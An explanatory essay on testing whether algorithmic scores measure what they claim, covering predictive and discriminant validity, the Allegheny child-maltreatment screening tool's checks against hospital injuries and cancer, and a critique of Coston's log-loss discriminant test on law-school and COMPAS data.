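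The advantage disappears when the predictions are compared with the questionnaire. The diagnostic score correlated 0.58 with the questionnaire. A model that only copied the diagnostic score, with a correlation of 0.90, would be expected to correlate about 0.52 with the questionnaire (0.90 × 0.58), and the actual correlation was 0.53. By the same calculation, the life-history predictions would correlate only 0.33 with the questionnaire if they were just a poor copy of the diagnostic score. They correlated 0.55, so they probably contain information about depression that the ten yes-or-no answers don't.

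The other two models, GPT-4o and LLaMA-3 70B, showed much the same pattern. But the sample was small, and each correlation with the questionnaire has a margin of error of about ±0.13. When Li and colleagues compared people's ranks instead of their exact scores, predictions from the diagnostic interview still did modestly better for all three models, such as 0.61 versus 0.55 for GPT-4 Turbo. They also added the questionnaire's items to the prompt for this comparison, so the criterion was not the only change.

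The questionnaire is not fully independent either, because it covers nearly the same symptoms over the same two weeks and the same person answers it. Someone who plays down problems will probably do so on the questionnaire and in both interviews. The questionnaire is therefore a good check on whether the model was merely reproducing the diagnostic answers, but a poor check on whether those symptoms are the right definition of depression.

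The life-history interview also overlapped somewhat with the diagnostic score, because it asked about sleep and appetite, which are both symptoms on the list. Leaving sleep out of the comparison lowered the correlation by about 0.04, and leaving out appetite made almost no difference, so these two questions evidently don't explain most of the 0.57 correlation. A better language model might well raise that figure, but no improvement in the model would make the 0.90 evidence of validity.

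### Reading the two tests together

In the table below, ratings pass the predictive test if they correlate with a related outcome about as much as expected, and the discriminant test if they correlate with a distinct outcome no more than expected.

| Predictive test | Discriminant test | Likely meaning if both reference outcomes are sound | Explanations that remain open if they are not |
|---|---|---|---|
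| Pass | Pass | The ratings reflect good work and little favouritism | Favouritism affects both the ratings and the predictive reference, and the discriminant reference is too insensitive to show it; the ratings share data or raters with the predictive reference |
| Pass | Fail | The ratings reflect both good work and favouritism | The ratings reflect only favouritism, and so does part of the predictive reference; the discriminant reference partly reflects good work |
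| Fail | Pass | The ratings are mostly noise, or reflect some other nuisance factor | The predictive reference has little to do with good work; favouritism pushes it and the ratings in opposite directions; there were too few cases |
| Fail | Fail | The ratings reflect favouritism and little good work | The ratings are half-good and the predictive reference is too noisy; the chain was wrong about which outcome goes with good work |

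Even with two sound reference outcomes, passing both tests only shows that the ratings are free of the nuisance factor the chain tested for. Managers might also prefer people who share their sense of humour, and testing the ratings against day-shift hours would not reveal that.

Passing both tests can be uninformative if the reference outcomes are poor. The rival chain's ratings contain no information about good work, but their correlations of 0.48 with bonuses and 0.04 with height would look like good predictive validity and excellent discriminant validity.

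Good ratings can also fail the discriminant test. Suppose managers reward their best workers by moving them to the day shift, so that day-shift hours have a loading of 0.5 on good work and none on favouritism. Good ratings would then correlate 0.40 with day-shift hours, almost the same as the 0.42 used to identify the half-good ratings. A chain that didn't know about the reward would wrongly attribute the correlation to favouritism.

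When a prediction fails, Cronbach and Meehl advise considering how well other evidence supports each assumption behind it. If the chain's ratings didn't predict who stays, but many different studies had shown that good salespeople stay longer, the problem would probably be the ratings. If the ratings had already predicted sales, complaints and mystery shoppers' reports, the chain would have more reason to doubt that good salespeople stay longer. Most cases fall in between, and then the failure shows only that the ratings and the theory can't both be relied on.

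### Who decides what is related

The correlation cannot show which factor is the construct, because swapping the names of the two factors swaps *a* with *b* and *c* with *d*, which leaves *ac* + *bd* unchanged. For example, a correlation with sales that supports the ratings as a measure of good work would count against them as a measure of favouritism.

Collecting more proxies doesn't remove the need for judgment. Latent class analysis, for example, estimates a hidden yes-or-no outcome from several imperfect records of it. As Guerdan and colleagues note, it assumes that the records are independent of each other given the true outcome. Ratings, bonuses and awards from the same manager violate this assumption, so the estimate could reflect the manager's preferences instead of the hidden outcome.

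Of the experts Guerdan and colleagues would consult, the most useful for judging *c* and *d* are probably the people who know how each record is made. A payroll clerk may know that bonuses depend on the manager's wishes, and a night-shift worker may know which sales the system credits to the day shift, neither of which a data scientist could learn from two columns of numbers alone.

Experts can also disagree about the construct. Cronbach and Meehl imagine one psychologist who uses "aggressiveness" to mean open attacks on other people and another who includes repressed hostility. Evidence that convinces the second psychologist that a test measures aggressiveness will convince the first that it doesn't. Cronbach and Meehl conclude that public validation is impossible unless a test's users accept substantially the same theory of the construct.

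The chain could have this problem with helpfulness to colleagues. Colleagues' opinions belong in the predictive test if helping is part of doing the job well, but in the discriminant test if the job is only to sell, because they could then just be a record of popularity. No correlation can settle this, because it is a disagreement about what the chain should value in its staff. Jacobs and Wallach want people to treat such debates openly as debates about values. They argue that the people a system affects have more difficulty taking part when the debate takes place inside the mathematics.

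In one demonstration, Coston treats being under 25 as an impermissible outcome for a tool that predicts reoffending. A court may legitimately consider a defendant's age, but Coston wants to find out whether the score contains anything beyond age. Coston accepts re-arrest as the permissible outcome only with strong reservations, and says others could dispute the choice.

Researchers can easily use an outcome for the wrong test. Depression makes people less satisfied with their lives, so a predictive test should find a negative correlation between predicted depression and life satisfaction. Li and colleagues found this correlation but describe it as evidence of discriminant validity. A discriminant test would need an outcome that is unrelated to depression but reflects something else the model might pick up, such as how talkative people are in interviews (if talkativeness really were unrelated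 to depression).

As with the list of related outcomes for a predictive test, the chain should decide which outcomes are related and which are distinct before it sees any results. If it instead correlates its ratings with ten records, then calls the five with the highest correlations "related" and the other five "distinct", the ratings will appear to pass both tests even if they reflect only favouritism. This can happen without dishonesty, because people who have seen a correlation can sincerely find a reason for the label that fits it. They might call bonuses "related" if the correlation is high, because bonuses are supposed to reward good work, or "distinct" if it is low, because managers give them to their friends.

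A written plan makes this harder. For each reference outcome, the chain could record who produces it, roughly how much it depends on good work and on favouritism, and what correlation would count as a failure. Honest answers to the first two would probably be enough to rule out bonuses.

Sometimes a result shows that people put an outcome in the wrong category, and they should then be able to reclassify it. Cronbach and Meehl allow an investigator to revise the theory after a failed prediction, but require new data to test the revised version. Coston similarly warns against repeatedly changing the model, its inputs or the definition of a proxy until the test gives the desired result. If the chain discovers that the day shift is a reward for good work, it can reclassify day-shift hours, but it should check the new interpretation on employees outside the original sample.

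## A child-maltreatment score checked against injuries and cancer

When someone calls the child-welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, a call screener and a supervisor decide whether to send an investigator. But if the caller alleges abuse or severe neglect, the county must begin an investigation within 24 hours. About 17% of reports in 2015 were of this kind. For the others, which may concern a parent's drug use or a family's lack of housing, the staff use their judgment. Since August 2016 they have also had a score from the Allegheny Family Screening Tool.

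The tool predicts foster-care placement from county records on everyone named in the call, such as earlier referrals, time in jail, juvenile probation and use of mental-health services. It scores every child on the call, and the screener sees only the highest score, out of 20. *Allegheny Family Screening Tool* (Vaithianathan, Kulick and colleagues, 2019) describes the rules for the second version, which the county introduced in December 2018. If the highest score is above 17 and a child on the call is 16 or younger, the default is to investigate, and a supervisor who disagrees must explain why in writing. This rule covers 24% of referrals.

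### Foster care as the label

An agency has to seek a foster-care placement and a court has to order it, so the label depends on officials' decisions as well as parents' behavior. Several of the tool's inputs also reflect the agency's past actions, including earlier placements of the same child. A model could therefore predict placement well by learning which families the agency tends to act on. Vaithianathan and colleagues, who developed the tool, call this a valid concern. Coston mentions a similar worry, that child-welfare algorithms may simply flag families who have more contact with social services.

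The alternatives also had problems. According to Allegheny County's *Developing Predictive Risk Models to Support Child Maltreatment Hotline Screening Decisions* (2019), which includes the developers' first report from 2017, substantiation was not very meaningfully defined for the less serious calls. Deaths and near-deaths from maltreatment were too rare. Only 21 children died or nearly died this way more than 50 days after a call made between April 2010 and February 2015.

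The first version of the tool also had a second model, which predicted whether someone would report a child again after the county had declined to investigate. The developers dropped it, partly because repeated calls can come from custody disputes and Black children are most overrepresented at the referral stage. Their check of both models against hospital records also contributed to the decision, because it showed that the re-referral scores added nothing to the placement scores in identifying children with injuries.

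### The comparison with hospital records

The main published evidence on injuries is *Hospital Injury Encounters of Children Identified by a Predictive Risk Model*, published in August 2020. Vaithianathan, Putnam-Hornstein and colleagues linked 47,305 children referred between April 2010 and May 2016 to the records of Children's Hospital of Pittsburgh. They counted emergency visits and admissions, and compared children with the top 5% of scores to those in the bottom half. The table gives the number of children per 100 with each kind of encounter, with 95% confidence intervals.

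| Hospital encounter | Top 5% of scores | Bottom half |
|---|---|---|
| Any injury | 14.5 (13.1–15.9) | 4.9 (4.7–5.2) |
| Abuse-related injury | 2.0 (1.5–2.6) | 0.2 (0.2–0.3) |
| Suicide or self-harm | 1.0 (0.6–1.4) | 0.1 (0.1–0.1) |

(Some copies of the abstract give these rates per 1,000, but the intervals only fit rates per 100. The top group had about 2,365 children, and a rate of 14.5% in a group that size has a margin of error of about 1.4 percentage points, as in the table.)

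High-scoring children were about three times as likely to have a hospital encounter for an injury, and roughly ten times as likely to have one for abuse or self-harm. As a placebo test, Vaithianathan and colleagues also checked hospital encounters for cancer and found no association with the scores.

The tenfold differences are based on fairly few children, about 47 with abuse injuries and 24 with self-harm in the top group. They also compare only the two ends of the scale, which leaves out almost half of the children. The screening rule has the harder task of separating the top quarter of referrals from all the others.

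### Which came first

The hospital encounters in the 2020 study date from 2002 to 2015, but the first referral was in 2010. Although the abstract mentions a "follow-up period", those dates would allow an injury from before a referral to count as a successful prediction, such as a broken arm in 2004 for a child referred in 2014.

The developers' first report did count such cases. It used each child's highest score from any referral and matched it with hospital events from any time since 2002. Using the highest score is also a problem because a child with many referrals has more chances to get a high score, and an injury can lead to a referral.

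Some of the later analyses avoid this. The same report separates children referred in the two years before a hospital event from those referred in the two years after. The average score was nearly the same in both groups for physical assault (15.0 before the event and 15.1 after) and identical for accidental falls (12.0). For self-harm, however, it was 14.5 before and 17.0 after. One likely reason is that hospital treatment for self-harm leads to mental-health care, which is then added to the county's records and raises the score.

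In their 2019 report, Vaithianathan and colleagues also counted only encounters that followed a referral. They used 82,211 records, one for each child on each call, and compared referrals that met the high-risk rule with all others. The results are *odds ratios*. The odds of an event are the chance that it happens divided by the chance that it doesn't, and an odds ratio of 1 means the two groups have the same odds.

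| Encounter after the referral | Odds ratio | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Any injury | 1.73 | 1.67–1.80 |
| Abuse-related injury | 1.46 | 1.34–1.59 |
| Suicide | 1.71 | 1.48–1.97 |
| Cancer | 1.23 | 0.95–1.61 |

The score predicts later injuries, and timing alone doesn't explain the association. But the association is much weaker here than in the 2020 comparison. In 2020 the scores were far more closely related to abuse injuries than to injuries in general, while in this table they are slightly more closely related to injuries in general.

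Comparing the top quarter with everyone else should give smaller differences than comparing the extremes, but that doesn't obviously explain the change of order. Injuries from before the referral might explain it, if the 2020 study included them, because a doctor who suspects abuse has to report it, and the report then produces a score. The two analyses may also differ in how they classified abuse or chose a score for each child. Until someone distinguishes between these explanations, 1.46 seems a safer guide than tenfold to how well the tool's high-risk rule predicts abuse injuries.

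### What the injuries depend on

Hospital records have advantages as a reference outcome. The doctor who treats a broken arm doesn't decide whether the child goes into foster care. The scores could not have influenced anyone, because the developers calculated them for calls made before the tool existed. Most children in the county use this hospital, so the records aren't limited to families on public insurance.

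The records still aren't fully independent of the agency. A caseworker may tell a parent to have a bruise examined, and an injury that would have gone unrecorded becomes a hospital encounter. A doctor who knows that the county is investigating a family may be quicker to record an injury as abuse. (Foster care may also prevent some injuries, which would make the score look less predictive than it is.)

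Poverty is probably a bigger problem. The second version's inputs include the neighbourhood poverty rate and whether Medicaid, the public insurance for people on low incomes, paid for the child's birth. Hospital visits for assault also tend to be more common among children from disadvantaged neighbourhoods. A score that reflected only poverty would therefore probably predict some of the same injuries.

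Accidental falls provide a partial check, although the developers didn't present them as one. In the first report, children with a score of 20 were 17 times as likely as children with a score of 1 to have a hospital encounter for assault and 21 times as likely to have one for self-harm, but only 1.4 times as likely to have one for a fall. If high-scoring children just went to hospital more readily, they should also have had many more recorded falls. These figures have the timing problems described above, but the average scores before a hospital event show a similar contrast, at 15.0 for assault and 12.0 for falls. This is some of the best evidence in the tool's favour. It does less to rule out poverty as an explanation, because poverty may be much more closely related to assault than to falls.

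The hospital codes for physical assault cover assaults by anyone, including another teenager in a street fight. The tool is also meant to help with calls that do not allege abuse or severe neglect. Many of those calls concern problems such as an unsafe home or a parent's addiction, which can harm a child for years without leading to an emergency department visit. Injuries are therefore a reasonable check of whether the score reflects physical danger, but a weak one of whether it identifies neglect.

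Deaths and near-deaths from maltreatment are less ambiguous. The 2019 report counted those that occurred more than 50 days after a referral and found that each additional point of score was associated with about 0.07 more per 1,000 (interval 0.04 to 0.11). The numbers are small, but the association is in the right direction and unlikely to be due to chance.

### Cancer as a placebo

A negative control must be something maltreatment doesn't cause, and it must also share the suspected bias. Childhood cancer meets the first requirement but is much less convincing on the second. Poor children are not much more likely than others to get cancer, and a child who has it will nearly always be treated in a specialist hospital, whether or not the family has a caseworker. A score that measured only poverty or contact with services would probably pass this test.

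Cancer is a better check on the data. If high-scoring children were easier to match to hospital records, or less likely to move away, they would appear to have more encounters of every kind, including those for cancer. That made the test worth running, even though it doesn't address the developers' concern about predicting the system's response.

The cancer test also had few cases. The width of the interval in the 2019 table suggests that roughly 270 of the 82,211 records, or one in 300, had a later cancer encounter. With that many cases, the test had about an 80% chance of detecting an odds ratio of 1.46, the figure for abuse injuries, and only a 50% chance of detecting one of 1.3. If cancer was equally rare in the 2020 study, about eight children in the top 5% would have had it. Chance alone could easily have made that number three or fourteen, so a 50% increase in risk would have gone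 unnoticed.

The estimate of 1.23 is compatible with no association, but the interval also includes 1.46. The association with cancer appears weaker than the association with injuries in general, but these data can't show that the score is more closely related to abuse injuries than to cancer.

The result was worse among children who were not Black. Their odds ratio for cancer was 1.68 (interval 1.16 to 2.43), slightly higher than their odds ratio for abuse injuries, 1.60. For Black children, the odds ratio for cancer was 0.90. The 1.68 could be due to chance. Even if the score were unrelated to cancer, testing two separate groups would give about a 10% chance of at least one significant result. Many children also appear in the data more than once, so the true interval may be wider. Still, Vaithianathan and colleagues ran the test to find results like this one, and this one doesn't fit their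 conclusion that the tool identifies "children at risk of abuse-related injuries only".

### A more demanding test

A better discriminant outcome would be common, depend on poverty and contact with services, and have little to do with maltreatment. Emergency visits for colds and ear infections would be better than asthma attacks. Families without a regular doctor are more likely to take a child with an earache to the emergency department, and the earache rarely has much to do with maltreatment. With asthma, a parent who doesn't give a child prescribed medicine may be guilty of medical neglect, so a good maltreatment score should predict some attacks.

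The hospital's records should already contain these visits. If such a visit followed 5% of referrals, an odds ratio of 1.2 would have an interval from about 1.12 to 1.29, far narrower than the one for cancer.

The county could decide in advance how to read the result. An odds ratio close to 1 would be good evidence that the score doesn't just reflect who uses the emergency department. An odds ratio of 1.4 or more would count against the tool, because the score would track colds about as closely as it tracks abuse injuries. A result in between would be hard to interpret, since hardship can also make maltreatment more likely, and in that case even an accurate score would have some association with colds.

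In that case, the county could build a crude score from only Medicaid coverage and neighbourhood poverty and see how well it predicts abuse injuries. It could also repeat the injury analysis among children on Medicaid in similar neighbourhoods. If the tool predicted abuse injuries little better than the crude score, or if its odds ratio fell to nearly 1 among families with similar incomes, its success with injuries would be weak evidence that it measures maltreatment.

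### The critics and the county

In 2023, Marissa Gerchick and co-authors published *The Devil is in the Details*, an audit of the tool, with the American Civil Liberties Union and the Human Rights Data Analysis Group. They argue that an algorithm's design choices can function as policy decisions. According to the MacArthur Foundation, which funds both organisations, the choices they criticised include assessing risk by association, using behavioural-health data that often reveal a disability, and giving families no way to amend past data.

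HRDAG (2023), the data group's own account, quotes the audit team's complaint that some predictors cast "permanent suspicion" on families. The second version's inputs include whether an alleged perpetrator has ever been in the county jail and whether a parent has ever been on juvenile probation, and a family can't change either answer once it is yes.

*Algorithmic Harms in Child Welfare* (2023) also criticizes how people use the tool. It cites one study in which decisions based on the tool's predictions were racially biased and workers reduced the bias by overriding the tool. In other research, call screeners had little information about how the tool worked, considered it unreliable, and made a game together of guessing how it would behave.

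The injury results make it seem unlikely that the score reflects only the agency's habits, but they don't address the complaint about permanent suspicion. A parent's or grandparent's old record could predict injuries well and still be an unfair reason to investigate a family today.

The developers' replies mostly concern accuracy and human oversight. They wrote in 2017 that they never intended the algorithm to replace human decisions. Allegheny County's web page *Allegheny Family Screening Tool* cites a pre-launch ethical review that found the tool appropriate, particularly because it was more accurate than the alternatives. The reviewers thought that not using the most accurate measure would raise its own ethical problems.

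That is a reasonable argument if "accurate" refers to maltreatment, but the developers compared the model with other methods on how well they predicted removal from home. In one comparison, the Allegheny model's highest-risk group was 23 times as likely to be removed as its lowest-risk group, compared with 9 times for a tool used in California. In another, 27% of the referrals with the highest scores led to removal, compared with 15% of an equally large group chosen because someone on the call had at least two referrals in the past year. Neither comparison should reassure someone who doubts that removal is a good proxy for maltreatment.

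The tool remains in use. In August 2026, Allegheny County said that the tool supports call screeners and supervisors, and that the county had helped other jurisdictions assess similar tools.

### Hello Baby

The county has a related model for newborns in Hello Baby, a program that offers support to all families with a new baby. The model identifies the 5% of families who are offered the most intensive services. Parents can opt out of the scoring, and selected families can refuse the services. Vaithianathan, Benavides-Prado and colleagues (2025), in *Using a Predictive Risk Model to Prioritize Families for Prevention Services*, trained the model on births from 2012 to 2015 to predict whether the county would remove a child from home before age three.

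On 13,155 births held out from training, the AUC was 0.93. The county removed 19.9% of the children in the top 5%, and they made up 54% of all removals. (The paper labels the first figure recall and the second precision, but the usual names are the other way round.) The model was then checked against outcomes it had not been trained on. These are some of the risks for the top 5% relative to everyone else:

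| Outcome within three years of the birth | Relative risk | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Mother spent a night in the county jail | 30.5 | 25.7–36.3 |
| Mother died | 27.4 | 11.7–64.2 |
| Mother was homeless | 14.8 | 12.2–18.0 |
| Child died or nearly died from violence, accident or maltreatment | 5.5 | 3.4–9.0 |
| Child died from any cause | 3.5 | 2.6–4.7 |

Vaithianathan and colleagues regard the deaths and near-deaths as the closest thing to "ground truth" in the county's records. There were about 93 in the whole group of 52,520 births, and the relative risk implies that about 21 were in the top 5%. That is a rate of 8 per 1,000, so more than 99% of the selected families had no such event. (The calculation includes the births used for training, which may flatter the model slightly.)

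This validation had no placebo outcome, but it compared the model with selecting families by poverty or the mother's age. Selecting a similar number of families at random from those on Medicaid, or selecting teenage mothers, gave relative risks of 2.8 to 3.3 for the same deaths and near-deaths. The rate was about 5 per 1,000, against 8 per 1,000 for the model. The model therefore seems to contain some information beyond poverty or the mother's youth, though much less than a comparison with the whole population suggests. About 88% of the mothers in its top group were on Medicaid, compared with 28% of all mothers.

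The largest ratio in the table is for the mother's time in jail. Relative risks depend partly on how predictable an outcome is, so this ratio doesn't show that the model mainly predicts jail. The model's designers considered criminal-justice records as inputs, and a mother's arrest can also be the reason for a child's removal. Whether the result bears on predictive or discriminant validity is still open to question. If a programme aims to find parents in serious difficulty, it should find a mother who is about to go to jail, and the result is evidence of predictive validity.

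For a tool that helps decide whom to investigate, the same result would be a reason to worry that the score might reflect a parent's trouble with the police more than danger to the child. *AI Mismatches* (2025) compares the county's two systems as separate cases and distinguishes what each model predicts from the action it supports. Hello Baby's mistakes may waste a place on a voluntary programme, whereas a mistaken high score from the screening tool can lead to a family being investigated.

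## A statistical test of discriminant validity

Suppose the retail chain's score has an AUC of 0.62 for meeting the sales target and 0.60 for working the day shift. The score may predict sales slightly better, or the difference may be due to chance. Coston proposes a hypothesis test for such cases, instead of judging by eye whether the difference is large enough.

The analyst sorts the recorded outcomes into *permissible* ones, such as the sales target, and *impermissible* ones, such as the day shift or a sensitive attribute like race. All must be yes-or-no outcomes. An algorithm meets Coston's definition if its prediction error is larger for the impermissible outcome than for every permissible one.

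### Log loss and recalibration

Coston usually measures error by *log loss*, which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the forecast gave to what happened. If the forecast gives an employee a 90% chance of meeting the target, the loss is 0.11 if she meets it and 2.30 if she misses it. A 50% forecast has a loss of 0.69 either way. Log loss penalizes confident mistakes heavily, so a 99% forecast that turns out wrong has a loss of 4.61. The alternative is the *Brier score*, the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome (counted as 1 or 0). It cannot exceed 1, so it penalizes confident mistakes less.

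Log loss needs a probability for each outcome, and the chain's score is at best a probability of getting a good rating. A score of 0.8 doesn't mean an 80% chance of working days. Coston therefore converts the score separately for each outcome by *Platt scaling*, which fits the curve

probability = 1 / (1 + exp(*A* × score + *B*))

to a set of people who are not part of the final test. *A* determines how steeply the probability changes with the score, and *B* sets its general level. If high scorers are less likely than others to work days, *A* simply changes sign, so the forecast still uses the information. If the score has nothing to do with the outcome, *A* comes out near zero and everyone gets the same forecast, which is the base rate.

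### The signed-rank test

After recalibration, each person has one loss for the permissible outcome and one for the impermissible outcome. Here are invented figures for five of the chain's employees:

| Employee | Forecast of meeting target | Target | Loss | Forecast of working days | Shift | Loss | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.70 | met | 0.36 | 0.65 | nights | 1.05 | +0.69 |
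| B | 0.60 | met | 0.51 | 0.60 | nights | 0.92 | +0.41 |
| C | 0.50 | missed | 0.69 | 0.55 | nights | 0.80 | +0.11 |
| D | 0.40 | missed | 0.51 | 0.50 | days | 0.69 | +0.18 |
| E | 0.30 | met | 1.20 | 0.44 | nights | 0.58 | −0.62 |

A positive difference means the score predicted the employee's sales better than it predicted their shift. The null hypothesis is that the score predicts the impermissible outcome at least as well as the permissible one.

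The Wilcoxon signed-rank test ranks the differences by size, ignoring their signs, then restores the signs and adds up the ranks. C has the smallest difference and gets rank 1, followed by D, B, E and A. The total is 1 + 2 + 3 − 4 + 5 = 7. If plus and minus were equally likely at every rank, all 32 possible patterns of signs would be equally likely, and 7 of them give a total of 7 or more. The *p-value*, the probability of a result at least this favourable if the score were no better at predicting sales, is 7/32, or 0.22. The chain would need a p-value of 0.05 or less to declare a pass.

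So the chain can't declare a pass, but it hasn't found a fault in its score either. With five employees, the score could pass only if all five had a plus sign (p = 1/32, or about 0.03). Coston stresses that a failure to reject the null hypothesis is inconclusive, because the algorithm may be predicting the wrong thing or the sample may be too small to show that it isn't. The procedure guarantees that an algorithm with the fault will rarely pass. Coston calls it an inverse fallacy to conclude from this that an algorithm that didn't pass probably has the fault.

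This puts the burden of proof on the algorithm's developers, which is sensible if the alternative is to deploy the algorithm without evidence that it is valid. But it also means that people who report "the model failed" are claiming more than the test can support.

### Several permissible outcomes

The chain might permit three outcomes: meeting the target, staying for two years and drawing no complaints. Each employee then has four losses, one for each of these outcomes and one for the impermissible outcome, the day shift. Coston ranks each employee's four losses from 1 (lowest) to 4 (highest) and averages the impermissible outcome's rank over all employees.

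If the four outcomes were interchangeable, the day shift would be equally likely to take any of the four ranks, and its average rank would be 2.5. The chain passes if the actual average is higher than chance could plausibly explain. The test checks this by repeatedly shuffling each employee's four losses among the four outcomes and recalculating the average rank. The p-value is roughly the share of shuffles that give an average at least as high as the actual one.

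Each additional impermissible outcome tested is another chance to pass by luck. *Holm's correction* limits this risk. With three tests, the smallest p-value must be below 0.05/3 (about 0.017), the next below 0.025 and the largest below 0.05. If a p-value misses its threshold, that test and any with larger p-values fail. For example, p-values of 0.01, 0.02 and 0.04 would all pass. The simpler Bonferroni correction would require all three to be below 0.017, so only the first would pass.

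### Law-school admissions

Coston tried the method on data from the Law School Admission Council. In the example, a hypothetical admissions office wants to predict who will succeed in law school. It fits a logistic regression that predicts whether a student's first-year grades are above the median, using only undergraduate grades and the score on the LSAT, the law school entrance test. Coston used half of the data for training, a quarter for recalibration and a quarter for the test itself.

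The permissible outcomes were first-year grades, cumulative grades and passing the bar exam. Race, recorded only as white or non-white, and gender were impermissible. Coston used adversarial training to make a second model that hides students' race. The table gives the AUC of both models.

| Outcome | Logistic regression | Model trained to hide race |
|---|---|---|
| First-year grades | 0.63 | 0.60 |
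| Cumulative grades | 0.65 | 0.62 |
| Passing the bar exam | 0.76 | 0.65 |
| Race | 0.89 | 0.64 |
| Gender | 0.50 | 0.49 |

The logistic regression passed the test for gender, with a p-value of about 0. Gender was the worst-predicted of the four outcomes for 45.7% of people and the best-predicted for 2.4%. The model failed the test for race, with a p-value of about 1. Race was the best-predicted outcome for 91% of people and the worst-predicted for 5%.

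The hypothesis is one-sided, so a p-value of about 1 means that the same test run in the opposite direction would give a p-value near 0. "Inconclusive" therefore understates the result. It isn't due to having too few students, and adding more would only confirm that the loss for race is lower.

Adversarial training made the model much worse at predicting race and somewhat worse at predicting everything else, but the p-value for race was still about 1. A model that predicted bar passage instead of first-year grades had almost the same AUCs as the original. Coston considers the results a serious concern about validity, since a model meant to predict academic success appears to be better at predicting race.

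The permissible outcomes also have faults here. Coston points out that grades and bar passage may depend on which school a student attended. If strong students go to schools with harder competition, many will get middling grades, and a good measure of ability will seem to predict those grades poorly. The public data are also missing some students, particularly non-white ones.

### COMPAS

The second trial used COMPAS scores from Broward County, Florida. The permissible outcome was re-arrest within two years, and the impermissible outcomes were being under 25 and being Black. Coston warns that the data leave out defendants who stayed in jail.

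COMPAS had an AUC of 0.70 for re-arrest, 0.69 for being under 25 and 0.68 for being Black. The test gave a p-value of about 1 for age, so COMPAS did not pass. A logistic regression that Coston trained on the same data, with age among its inputs, did not pass either.

For race, the p-value was 0.0255. That would have passed as a single test, but there were two tests, so the threshold was 0.025 and COMPAS narrowly failed. An appendix table in the same paper reports a p-value of about 0 for what appears to be the same comparison, and lists it as a pass. It isn't clear why the two figures differ, and until it is, the result for race should probably not count for or against COMPAS.

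The age test was meant to look for a risk signal beyond youth, but comparing losses doesn't really reveal one. A score made up equally of age and criminal record could predict age very well and still contain a lot of information about who will be re-arrested among people of the same age. A direct test is to calculate the AUC for re-arrest separately among younger and older defendants. If the AUC is well above 0.5 within narrow age bands, the score captures something besides age.

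### What base rates do to the comparison

A less prominent result suggests a problem with the test. Coston also treated high family income as an impermissible outcome for the admissions model. The model's AUC was 0.54 for income, barely better than chance, and 0.65 for cumulative grades. Yet the p-value was about 1, and the model's loss was lower on income than on grades for 92% of people.

About 8% of the students were in the high-income category. The following calculations require only the published figures and the formula for log loss, though Coston doesn't make them.

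Suppose the model's predictions contained no information about income. After recalibration, every student would have a predicted 8% chance of high income, and the loss for the 92% without it would be −ln 0.92, or about 0.08. To achieve a loss that low for grades, the model would have to assign a probability of at least 92% to the correct side of the median. A model with an AUC of 0.65 rarely assigns probabilities that high. Income would therefore appear "better predicted" for almost exactly the students who don't have a high income, which is what happened.

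The other 8% would have a loss of 2.53 for income, but they are too few to outweigh the rest in the signed-rank test. If 100 students all had forecasts of 50% for grades, the eight with high incomes would have the largest differences and take ranks 93 to 100, which add up to 772. The remaining 92 ranks, all with a minus sign, add up to 4,278.

In general, a forecast that only knows the base rate *q* has an average log loss of

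−*q* ln *q* − (1 − *q*) ln(1 − *q*).

This is 0.69 for a base rate of 50%, 0.28 for 8% and 0.25 for 93%. An outcome is easier to forecast without information about individuals when its base rate is further from 50%.

About 93% of the law students were white, and roughly half had above-median grades. A score with no predictive value would have a log loss of about 0.25 for race and 0.69 for grades, a gap of 0.44. Base rates alone therefore account for nearly nine-tenths of the 0.50 gap that Coston reports, or more if 94% of the students were white, as the appendix states.

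Adversarial training did not produce a pass, and could not have done so even if it had removed every trace of race from the model. Each white student would then have a loss of 0.07 for race, which is lower than the loss for either kind of grades. Even if the loss for bar passage were always lower still, race would rank second for the 93% of students who are white and at worst fourth for the rest. Its average rank would therefore be at most 2.14, and a pass requires an average rank above 2.5.

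The test would be equally hard to pass for a model whose scores carried no information about income. Such a model would pass on average log loss only if its loss for grades fell below 0.28, which requires an AUC of about 0.95 (assuming that scores follow bell curves of equal width among students with high and low grades). Hardly any model predicts grades that well.

Base rates can also produce a false pass, which is worse. Suppose someone tests the Allegheny score with foster-care placement as the permissible outcome and being on Medicaid as the impermissible one. About 13% of children are placed, and suppose half are on Medicaid. Suppose also that a random number replaces the risk score. Recalibration then gives every child a 13% chance of placement and a 50% chance of being on Medicaid. For the 87 of 100 children who are not placed, the loss is 0.14 for placement and 0.69 for Medicaid.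 Their ranks add up to 3,828, compared with 1,222 for the 13 children who are placed. The random number passes with a p-value below 0.00001.

Coston's standard is supposed to exclude random numbers, but a random number can satisfy the formal definition because it compares raw losses, which partly reflect how imbalanced an outcome is.

### Why recalibration does not solve it

Without Platt scaling, the admissions model passed the discriminant validity test for race. Coston treats this as an artefact of comparing outcomes with very different base rates, which seems right. The model's forecasts were meant for grades and cluster around 50%, but 93% of the people in the data are white, so the model looked bad at predicting race even though it ranked people by race very well.

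But recalibration builds the base rate into the forecasts, so race went from looking harder to predict than it was, which favoured the model, to looking easier than it was, which counted against the model.

Changing the measure of error doesn't help much either. Coston repeated the tests with Brier scores, reached the same verdicts and took this as a sign of robustness. But *Understanding metric-related pitfalls in image analysis validation* (2023) describes the Brier score as "highly prevalence-dependent". A forecast that always predicts the base rate *q* has a Brier score of *q*(1 − *q*), which is 0.25 for grades and 0.065 for race. The difference of 0.185 is close to the gap of 0.19 Coston reports.

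Coston also checked the method by treating cumulative grades as if they were impermissible and comparing them with first-year grades. As expected, the model didn't pass. But this check could not have revealed the problem, because both outcomes have a base rate of about 50%. A made-up label that was "yes" for a random 93% of students would have been a better test.

A June 2026 revision of the paper added the adversarially trained models and tables of correlations. It still reports the income result as a failure to establish discriminant validity, and its test for a single permissible outcome still compares the two losses directly.

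### Comparing each loss with a base-rate forecast

A simple correction is to measure how much the score improves on that of a forecast that uses only the base rate. *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation* (2025) describes such *skill scores*, where 1 is the best possible result and 0 is the result of not using a model. The *d2_log_loss_score* function in scikit-learn, a widely used programming library, returns the fraction by which a model reduces log loss relative to the base-rate forecast, which itself scores 0.

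Skill scores don't entirely remove the effect of base rates. A score that separates people equally well on two outcomes will usually have a lower skill score for the rarer one, just as its correlation with the rarer one is lower. AUC doesn't have this problem because it depends only on how the score ranks people. In *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions*, Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2024) reject the common complaint that AUC is misleading when an outcome is rare, though they add that no particular AUC makes a model useful.

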